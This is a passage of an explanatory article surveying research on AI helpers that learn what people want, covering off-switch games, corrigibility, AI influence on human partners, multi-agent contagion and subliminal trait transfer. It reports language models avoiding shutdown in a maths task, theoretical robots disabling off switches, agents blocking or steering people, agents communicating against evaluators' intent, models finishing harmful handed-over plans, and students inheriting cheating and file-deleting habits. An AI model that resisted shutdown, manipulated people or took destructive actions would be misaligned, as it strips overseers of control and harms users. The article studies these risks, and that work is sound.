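Agents may also write general lessons from their records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested how much the content of such lessons matters by giving an agent 30 tasks in simulated apps. The agent completed 23% of them without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed only about one task fewer with wrong lessons than with none, so the test shows the benefit of good lessons more clearly than the harm of bad ones.

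Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error, because the agent still keeps records of what it did while following that lesson and may draw the same conclusion from them again. Wang and colleagues found some signs of this in most of the settings they examined, where lessons descended from a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves. However, this is a correlation, and differences in task difficulty could also explain it.

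They tried two remedies. The first was to have GPT-5.5 filter new lessons before the agent could save them, which raised the agent's success rate on an online shopping test from 38.7% to 46.0%. The second was to keep the records but write fresh lessons for each task and discard those lessons afterwards.

| Model and test | Success when lessons are kept | Success when lessons are discarded |
|---|---|---|
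| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding lessons helped in all four cases, and the weaker model gained most. But a lesson that sounds right to a reviewer can still be wrong for the task. When the researchers combined the remedies by adding a fixed set of filtered lessons to the agent that discarded its own, its success on the shopping test fell from 56% to 44%.

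The researchers could measure whether a remedy worked in these tests because each task had a definite right result. A helper that remembers "she likes the long way home" has no right result to check that belief against, so it would do better to save it as a guess and ask her.

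## Can people still correct a helper, or does it come to steer them?

A helper that has misread someone does little harm if she can stop it in time. Suppose the robot watching the woman set the table starts moving her good glasses to a high shelf, and she reaches for its off switch. A robot built only to get the glasses onto the shelf has a reason to keep her from the switch because, as Stuart Russell has argued, a robot can't finish its job once it is off.

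*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposes a way to give a robot a reason to let a person press its off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, and it isn't sure what that is.

### Why an unsure helper lets people stop it

In their game, the robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once
- announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off
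- switch itself off.

The robot and the person receive the same reward, which is the value of the result to her. If the robot is off, the reward is zero.

Suppose moving the glasses is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6, because small children are coming, and −20 with probability 0.4, because she needs the glasses tonight. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she stops the plan only when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

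Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person always judges correctly:

advantage of waiting = the smaller of G and L

G is the probability that the plan is good times the gain if it is (here 0.6 × 10 = 6), and L is the probability that it is bad times the loss if it is (0.4 × 20 = 8). Waiting is therefore better by 6 than the robot's next best option, which is to switch itself off. The advantage disappears only if the robot is already sure whether the plan is good or bad.

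The argument works because her decision gives the robot evidence about what she wants. If lightning were about to cut the robot's power, the robot would learn nothing about the glasses from that and would have no reason to let the power go out.

### When the person makes mistakes or knows less

The robot has less reason to wait if the person sometimes allows a bad plan or stops a good one. The table uses the same values of +10 and −20.

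| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 10% of the time | Wait, person wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 5.7 |

Suppose a robot gains 10 points for a good action, loses 20 for a bad one and gets 0 for doing nothing. If it is 60% sure an action is good, it should wait for a person's decision, even if that person is wrong 30% of the time. If it is 90% sure, it should act without waiting for that person, because acting gains 7 points on average and waiting gains 5.7. It should then wait only for someone who is wrong less than about 18% of the time.

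Sometimes we would want a robot to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a robot that overestimates its knowledge would treat competent adults the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't find a plan worth proposing.

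A helper may also act without asking a person who never makes mistakes, if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The code works with either the old version of her operating system or the new one. The user knows which version she has, the assistant knows which version its code works with, and all four combinations are equally likely.

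| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user should say yes when she has the new system and no when she has the old one, which earns them 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 points if the assistant asks only about the new code, which might crash her computer, and runs the old code without asking, because at worst it fails harmlessly.

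If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would earn 2 points. More generally, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or the assistant less, can make the assistant ask less often.

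The off-switch game also lasts only one round and assumes that supervising the robot is no burden on the person. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better by staying on, doing nothing this round and proposing something else in the next.

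They suggest letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". Someone who chooses "shut down" when she could have said "wait" probably sees nothing useful for the robot to do, so it has no reason to stay on. The burden of asking is harder to remove. A robot that asks before picking up every mug would be useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking. In the glasses example, a robot that is 90% sure gains 2 points by asking someone who is always right, so it should act without asking if the interruption would be worse for her than losing 2 points.

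### When the helper's own model is wrong

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but the proof holds only if they haven't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single wrong sign in the reward function can remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus into a plus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. If she tells it to shut down, it carries on, because shutting down is worth 0.

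This robot is still unsure about θ and learns from what the person says. But her instructions can only move its estimate between 2 and 54, and it would ignore her in either case. The true value is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot.

If the robot has to obey a shutdown command automatically, she can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it does the other one. This earns 0.9 points on average. However, a faulty robot that can find a way round the switch will take it. Carey considers two ways of paying the robot to accept shutdown:

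- A large fixed payment makes even a working robot shut itself down.
- A payment equal to what the robot expects to earn by carrying on makes it nearly indifferent. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, such as spare parts.

He recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the robot's code is badly wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

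*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests ranking the robot's objectives instead of adding them together. In a sum, a large enough reward for finishing the task can outweigh the reward for obeying a shutdown command. If obedience ranks first, the robot considers the task only when choosing between equally obedient actions. With this ranking, the robot no longer has to be uncertain about what people want, but the designers still have to define obedience correctly.

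### What if the helper has learned all it can?

Another objection is that a helper's uncertainty won't last. The robot could disable its off switch, keep watching the woman until it knows what she wants, and then do it. In the glasses example with a 60% chance, waiting for a decision from someone who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 1.8, while learning what she wants for certain before acting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited in this way, since the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

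If the robot ends up with the right goal, the person has lost control of it but gets what she wanted. The result is much worse if the robot becomes confident of a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once they tell it which colour they like, it has no further reason to listen to them.

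The same article includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who supports the objection. Russell gave several replies:

- An AI could be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero.
- An AI that wants to keep watching can propose that too. It has a reason to ask unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless, which it isn't if the robot is standing on a railway line.
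- If the AI's final goal is only slightly wrong, so that people get 99.9% of the possible benefit, they are probably still far better off than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it expects that more evidence won't be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI's best guess far from what people value. An AI that foresaw the end of its search for evidence would also have a reason to resist shutdown now. In his view, an AI with a perfect learning rule would do the right thing, but people still couldn't switch it off.

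Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The example of the woman who always walks the long way home shows how this might happen. After five trips, the helper put the odds that she enjoys the walk at about 22,000 to 1. Suppose she now says she would rather get home quickly, and the helper assumes that people describe their wishes correctly 90% of the time. One such remark lowers the odds to about 2,400 to 1, and she would have to make five before the helper thought she probably didn't enjoy the walk.

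So she can correct this helper if she is patient. But if the helper's list of explanations doesn't include her being unaware of the shortcut, it may attribute every remark to politeness. Russell's answer is to make the list broad enough. That seems right in principle, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that the helper can't pick the right explanation from a broader list just by watching people.

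### Do language models let people switch them off?

Most current AI assistants are language models, which aren't built around an explicit probability for each possible goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test of 13 such models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Each model solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time.

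Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake and most of the problem came from one model. The results would also make sense if the models simply had a task to finish and had no information that the user would rather they stopped. That is encouraging when people can give clear instructions in advance, but less so when a helper has to work out what they want from their behaviour. Newer models have since replaced all three.

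Developers can also train models directly to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes seriously Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make a model reliably correctable. The main doubt is whether the habit would carry over to unfamiliar situations. The agent that learned to follow its partner between coloured spheres also behaved well throughout training, so good behaviour in training would not be enough to settle that doubt.

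### When nothing the person does gets through

A helper can be impossible to correct for a while even if it doesn't resist correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found this in their block-building example, where a person adds one block and a robot adds the last one. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or an L, with one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot is literal and assumes that she never makes a mistake. It expects her to start at the side every time if she wants the wide shape, but only half the time if she wants the L, because either block is then a good start. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b, then after seeing a side block its belief is:

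b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2, this comes to 1/3. The robot still gives the L a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the L. If she starts on top instead, the robot gives the L a probability of 1 and adds the last block at the side. Either way she gets the L, even if she wanted the wide shape.

This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2. Making her more reliable wouldn't change this, since the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

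The remedy is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that she chose her block partly to inform it. It imagines her working with a literal robot that usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. With a prior of 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, her average scores are:

| She wants | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
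| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now does better by placing the first block on top, because the imagined robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. A first block on the side therefore suggests that the person wants the wide shape. If she always picks the higher-scoring option, the pragmatic robot can be certain of her goal after one block, however low that goal's prior probability was.

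This certainty requires a separate signal for each goal, with no penalty for sending it, and a very reliable person. If she follows the scores in the table only loosely (β = 2), a side block raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to 42%, and the robot still builds the L. If she follows them more closely (β = 5), its belief reaches 71% and it builds the correct shape.

The literal robot fails partly because she has no other way to object. If she could say "not on top", or remove the last block as players do in Minecraft, she could correct that robot too. The example is a good reason to give people a way to object, especially when the helper's next step is hard to undo.

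### Learning to steer a partner

An off switch does little to protect people from influence they don't notice. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an AI to influence its partner in the video game Overcooked, using only recordings of people playing together.

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything out. Unlike behaviour cloning, it can combine parts of different recordings into a strategy that nobody used. In some recorded games a player put a plate on the counter, and in others a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The AI learned from these to leave a plate next to its partner to get the partner to serve the soup. The researchers checked the recordings and found that no one had passed a plate this way.

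The researchers then tested the AI with ten people under new scoring rules that only the AI knew. In one version, soup earned double points if the person delivered it. The AI and its partners averaged 220 points, about 50% more than with the best alternative method, according to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*. In another version, soup made only with tomatoes earned double points, and they averaged 165 points, about twice as many as with the alternatives.

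In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change people's habits. They added a network that summarizes the partner's recent behaviour and uses the summary to predict what will happen next, so the AI could adjust to the partner's current strategy. In the tomato game, the AI stood between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. Tracking the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly half on average.

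To check whether the AI was simply cooking better, Hong and colleagues paired it with a program that always fetched onions, whatever the AI did. All the methods then scored about the same, which is fairly strong evidence that the AI's gains with people came from influencing them. The researchers also report much higher scores at the end of a game than at the start, but this is weaker evidence because the first soup takes time to make.

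These partners benefited from the influence because they shared the score and didn't know about the bonus. The AI had the right goal, whereas a household helper usually has to guess it. A robot that wrongly concluded that someone should eat less salt could use the same method to keep her away from it. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword" and say that the AI needs a proper sense of its own uncertainty.

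Even a well-meant strategy may be unwelcome. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that blocking a cook's path could count as coercion. He said the field had not yet given people ways to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. For example, a person might let a system argue for a strategy but not force it on them.

### When a helper gains by getting in the way

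The AI in the kitchen blocked people to raise the score it shared with them. A helper with a badly chosen reward could gain by blocking people even when this lowers the shared score. Laidlaw and colleagues warn of this when discussing one of their unsuccessful Minecraft helpers, which they rewarded only for its own actions. Such a helper might stop the player from acting so that it could do the work itself.

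Suppose a house needs ten more blocks, and the player and helper can each place one per step. Working together, they finish in five steps and place five blocks each. If the helper instead spends the first two steps shutting the player out, the player places two blocks during those steps and the helper then places the other eight.

| | Blocks placed by helper | Blocks placed in total | Steps taken |
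|---|---|---|---|
| Working together | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Shutting the player out | 8 | 10 | 10 |

A helper rewarded only for the blocks it places itself may have an incentive to shut the player out, even though the house then takes twice as long to build. A shared reward removes that incentive, because shutting the player out leaves the total reward the same but delays it, and later rewards count for less. The researchers describe the incentive as a possibility and don't report seeing it. A company could create a similar incentive by judging a coding assistant on the share of the code it writes.

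A helper that shares a person's reward can still have reason to interfere. If the player often places wrong blocks, the helper can raise the shared score by keeping the player out, much as the self-driving car does better without the toddler's help. Garber and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Scott Emmons and others in which an assistant that shares a person's goal still has a reason to tamper with her observations, because people who see only part of a situation may act differently depending on what they see.

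Finally, a helper may earn more reward by making people easier to please. Suppose a woman likes tea and coffee equally, and a robot earns a point whenever it brings the drink she wants that morning. If it guesses, it is right half the time. If it brings coffee every day until she stops thinking about tea, it is right every time from then on. Science News reports that earlier research found a similar effect in recommender systems, where reinforcement learning can make users' preferences more predictable and easier to satisfy, even if the users wouldn't want that. Counting only the preferences she had at the start would remove this incentive, but the robot would then have to ignore the change if she stopped liking tea on her own.

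## What happens when AI agents watch and copy one another?

The observed agent can also be another AI agent. When several agents work on the same project, each may be able to read the others' messages, files and records. One language-model agent can take on another's behaviour in two ways:

- **By reading.** While it works, the agent reads something that another agent wrote, such as a message or a skill file, and acts on it. This doesn't change its neural network. Clearing its *context*, the text it is currently working from, removes the influence unless the agent has saved it to a file.
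- **By training.** A developer trains the agent on another agent's output, which changes the network itself.

Most of this research concerns social learning, not helping.

### Copying a colleague's skill files

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether agents improve more when they can copy each other's skill files. They put five copies of a language model in a group and gave each one questions whose answers had to meet several checkable requirements. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could do one of the following:

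- revise one of its skill files, using software that suggests changes and scores them on 100 training questions
- test a skill file again
- copy the skill file that another agent had just used, along with its score
- leave its files alone.

Each agent then used one of its files to answer a question, and earned rewards only for its own answers. The researchers compared groups that could copy with groups that couldn't, and counted every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agents read or wrote while learning.

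| Effect of being able to copy | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent copying | 36% | 8% |
| Average accuracy while learning | +0.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Final accuracy | −0.6 points | +1.0 points |
| Accuracy at equal cost | +0.1 points | +1.0 points |

GLM agents that could copy one another found good skills sooner, but those working alone had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents used about a third fewer tokens when they could copy, partly because copying a file avoids the 100-question test that every revision needs. Copying did not clearly make either model more accurate for the same number of tokens.

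Copying also left the groups with fewer independent ideas. At the end of a typical GPT-OSS run, all five agents had skill files descended from a single early revision, compared with almost five separate revisions without copying. If the shared revision contained a flaw that the training questions didn't reveal, all five agents could inherit it.

A simpler game helps explain why copying helped so little. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs, and could see what the others had chosen and earned. A conventional algorithm earned more when it could watch its peers, so the information was useful. But three language models earned 30% to 52% less per token when they could watch, though only the 52% drop was statistically clear.

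The models usually copied good choices. For GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found itself in 93% of comparable cases. The problem was that the group soon stopped looking for better options. Another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes used so many tokens deciding whom to copy that it had none left to make a choice. Jha and colleagues tried reserving tokens for the choice and, separately, forcing agents to explore. Each change fixed its target problem, but neither made agents that could watch others reliably better than agents that couldn't.

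The timing of copying seems to matter. In a further test, each agent copied exactly four times. GLM's final accuracy was 2.4 points higher when it spread the copying over the whole run than when it did it all in the first ten rounds, because waiting gave the other agents time to produce work worth copying.

### When agents can also talk

Agents that exchange messages, rather than only watching each other, can choose what to share and ask for what they need. Agents sometimes exchange messages without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate during evaluations began communicating with each other.

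*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 models. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. In the main test, each agent could test only eight inputs per function. All five agents had the same functions, but nobody told them so. If they tested different inputs and shared their results, they would have 40 results per function instead of eight.

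In some runs, the agents had a message board. Their instructions mentioned it but didn't ask them to use it. Perfect predictions earned the maximum score of 1, and always guessing the average output earned 0.5.

Only three models gained much from the board. Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.104. Four models posted nothing, and the rest posted but gained little or nothing.

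Argon used messages earlier, though it didn't post the most. In one run, Astra's agents first shared results after using seven of their eight tries. Argon's agents asked each other to hold their remaining tries, then divided up the testing. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually solved the problems alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help the other agents.

The researchers also removed the board and left a note in a shared folder. In the note, a made-up agent asked others to share their data. The instructions mentioned neither the note nor the folder. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight tries per function. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the note. Some Fable agents considered the note irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy.

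Caution brought no benefit here because the note was harmless and no agent had a reason to mislead the others. An agent that answers every stranger's note could be easier to manipulate when a note is harmful or another agent has a reason to mislead it.

### Bad behaviour after competitive games

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model behaves worse after interacting with badly behaved ones. Three players played classic games that set self-interest against cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other nothing. Each game lasted five rounds, and the players could chat before each decision.

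The researchers used yes-or-no questions to measure 12 traits before and after each game. They tracked a player whose instructions simply called it "a competitive game player". In some games, the other two players had the same instructions. In others, one was told to value cooperation and the other to win "by any means necessary", including lying.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across four antisocial traits, such as believing that the ends justify the means. A change of +10 means the player gave the antisocial answer to 10 more questions in every 100.

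| Model | All three neutral | One malicious player | Malicious player, instructions repeated | Malicious player, instructions repeated with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

DeepSeek and Llama became clearly more antisocial, gpt-oss hardly changed, and Qwen became slightly less antisocial. DeepSeek and Llama also changed when nobody was malicious, so competition alone had some effect on them. A malicious player made the change larger, especially for Llama.

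Repeating a model's original instructions before every turn made results worse on this average for all four models, even though long conversations can weaken the influence of instructions given at the start. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because much of a model's good behaviour comes from traits that its instructions don't mention. The repeated text described the model as competitive and didn't mention kindness or honesty. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

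Their own remedy adds the missing traits. Before the game, they find the traits for which the model agrees with at least 85% of the statements. During the game, they repeat the instructions along with some of those statements, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." In 33 of 40 combinations of model and trait, this did better by their criteria than repeating the instructions alone.

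The reminders came from the same collection of statements as the test questions, so the models' test scores may have improved more than their behaviour did. They also answered with the game still in their context, so the change might disappear in a new conversation.

### Why a shared belief is hard to remove

False beliefs can spread too. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely a small language model was to accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston when told how many of its ten peers accepted it.

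The probability that the model accepted a claim stayed low until enough peers agreed, then rose steeply. The number of peers needed depended on who they were and on the model's instructions. For a plausible temperature, three experts were enough, but it took more than nine unreliable sources. A model told to be gullible accepted the claim after hearing of one believer, while a model told to be very sceptical never accepted it.

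The researchers then linked 30 such agents in a network. The claim spread further when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, reaching 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in a more random network. Most agents need to hear a claim from several neighbours before they accept it, so a few agents that already accept it can spread it only if they share neighbours.

To test whether a belief would fade, Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave it up. They increased the number of these agents until every agent held the belief, then reduced the number to zero. The other agents kept believing it because each was surrounded by believers. The researchers conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. This is a good reason to correct a false claim before most agents accept it, since removing its original source later may achieve nothing.

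These agents had only the claim and their peers to go on, so no temperature reading could prove them wrong. Results were similar with a second small model and a claim about commuting times, but larger models that can check the facts might change their answers more easily.

### Finishing what another agent started

An agent may also take over another's unfinished work. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether it would carry on if that work was harmful. They built 20 simulated workplace tasks in areas such as medical privacy, refunds and software releases. Each model faced every task in three forms:

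1. It received an ordinary, legitimate request.
2. It received a harmful request directly.
3. It received the record of another agent that had accepted the same harmful request, looked into the case and prepared the harmful action. The only new instruction was "Continue."

The researchers counted harm only if the model being tested carried out the forbidden action itself.

| Model | Ordinary request | Direct harmful request | Taking over harmful work |
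|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that almost never causes harm in ordinary work, and refuses most harmful requests, may still complete a harmful plan that another agent hands it. Each model tried each form of a task only once, so a change of 5 percentage points represents a single task, and Qwen's last increase is weak evidence. The increases for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 are much more convincing, because no task moved in the opposite direction.

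The prepared action seems to have a strong influence. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues cut the other agent's record short at various points. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the record ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or text.

The researchers wrote these harmful records using a model with weakened safeguards, and tested only one handover at a time. They showed that an agent can pick up a harmful plan, but not that the plan would spread through a group.

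In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas spread between agents. They started with instructions that told an agent to hold an idea and pass it on, had a language model rewrite them many times, and kept the versions that spread best. They then gave the instructions to one of six agents in a simulated coding team.

Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In a separate test, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting. An idea survived if it led agents to write it into their memory files, although the message often changed as it passed from agent to agent. A skill file with instructions to pass it on could presumably spread the same way. The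 researchers consider such ideas a real but currently limited risk.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. This is called *distillation*. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment works like this:

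1. Instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to name owls, although it has seen only numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. One student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than chance.

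The effect was uneven. Training on numbers generated by teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made one model less likely to name those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

### Do the teacher and student need the same base model?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not between different base models. Their theory helps explain why. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine how its network behaves, to make its output more like the teacher's. If both began with the same weights, these adjustments tend to make the student more like the teacher in other ways too. A student that began with different weights can learn to produce similar lists without becoming more like the teacher in other ways.

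*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activity to bring out a trait also makes the model better at predicting text written by a copy of itself with that trait. The change improves predictions of text from a different model less reliably.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits can pass between different models, though usually much more weakly. They used versions of a small model that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their original training data, or both. In the table, a student counts as affected if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

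| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which removed any other pattern. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in this family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another family.

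Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the instructions. In one case, a student named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time with the standard instructions used in training, but only 13% of the time without them.

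Tang and colleagues produced the effect when training a whole network, so it doesn't require LoRA. Nief and colleagues still seem right that the effect is fragile, since small changes to the training or the instructions can greatly weaken it.

More complicated behaviour can pass to students too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been altered to cheat. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text as well as from the numbers it chose, so training on the published lists alone might have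 a weaker effect.

### Safe trajectories from an unsafe agent

Developers also train agents on other agents' trajectories, as in behaviour cloning. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether this can pass on a dangerous habit that the trajectories don't show. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it produce 400 trajectories for safe tasks such as listing records and writing reports. They removed every trajectory that matched any of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They then trained the student, a copy of the same base model, only on the remaining trajectories.

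The researchers then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or take a reversible action such as archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

Some of this increase came from training on short plans, which taught the student to commit to an action immediately, regardless of the teacher's habit. Even the student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions reached 6.9%. The researchers therefore ran another test in which agents could investigate first and their actions took effect.

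| Agent | Tasks ending in permanent destruction |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher that preferred reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the first test, three training runs with the same method gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things, so the habit appeared mainly when the instructions left the choice open.

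The insecure code that coding agents imitated contained visible flaws, but a reviewer can find almost nothing wrong with these trajectories. Dang and colleagues had a language model inspect the 1,200 they thought were clean, and it removed only one. The students trained afterwards were no less destructive.

The filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's trajectories, so the selection of remaining tasks could carry information about the teacher. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed to larger students when the filter removed little. The researchers don't know what transmits the habit.

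### What protects agents from each other?

A warning is the simplest defence for agents that influence each other through what they read. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. The warning takes little effort to add, although someone who knew about it might find wording that gets around it.

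Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent taking over a task check again whether it has permission for any action with serious consequences. A plan in another agent's record isn't permission. They also suggest limiting which agents can communicate, and explain the benefit with a model borrowed from epidemics:

new cases per case = d × q

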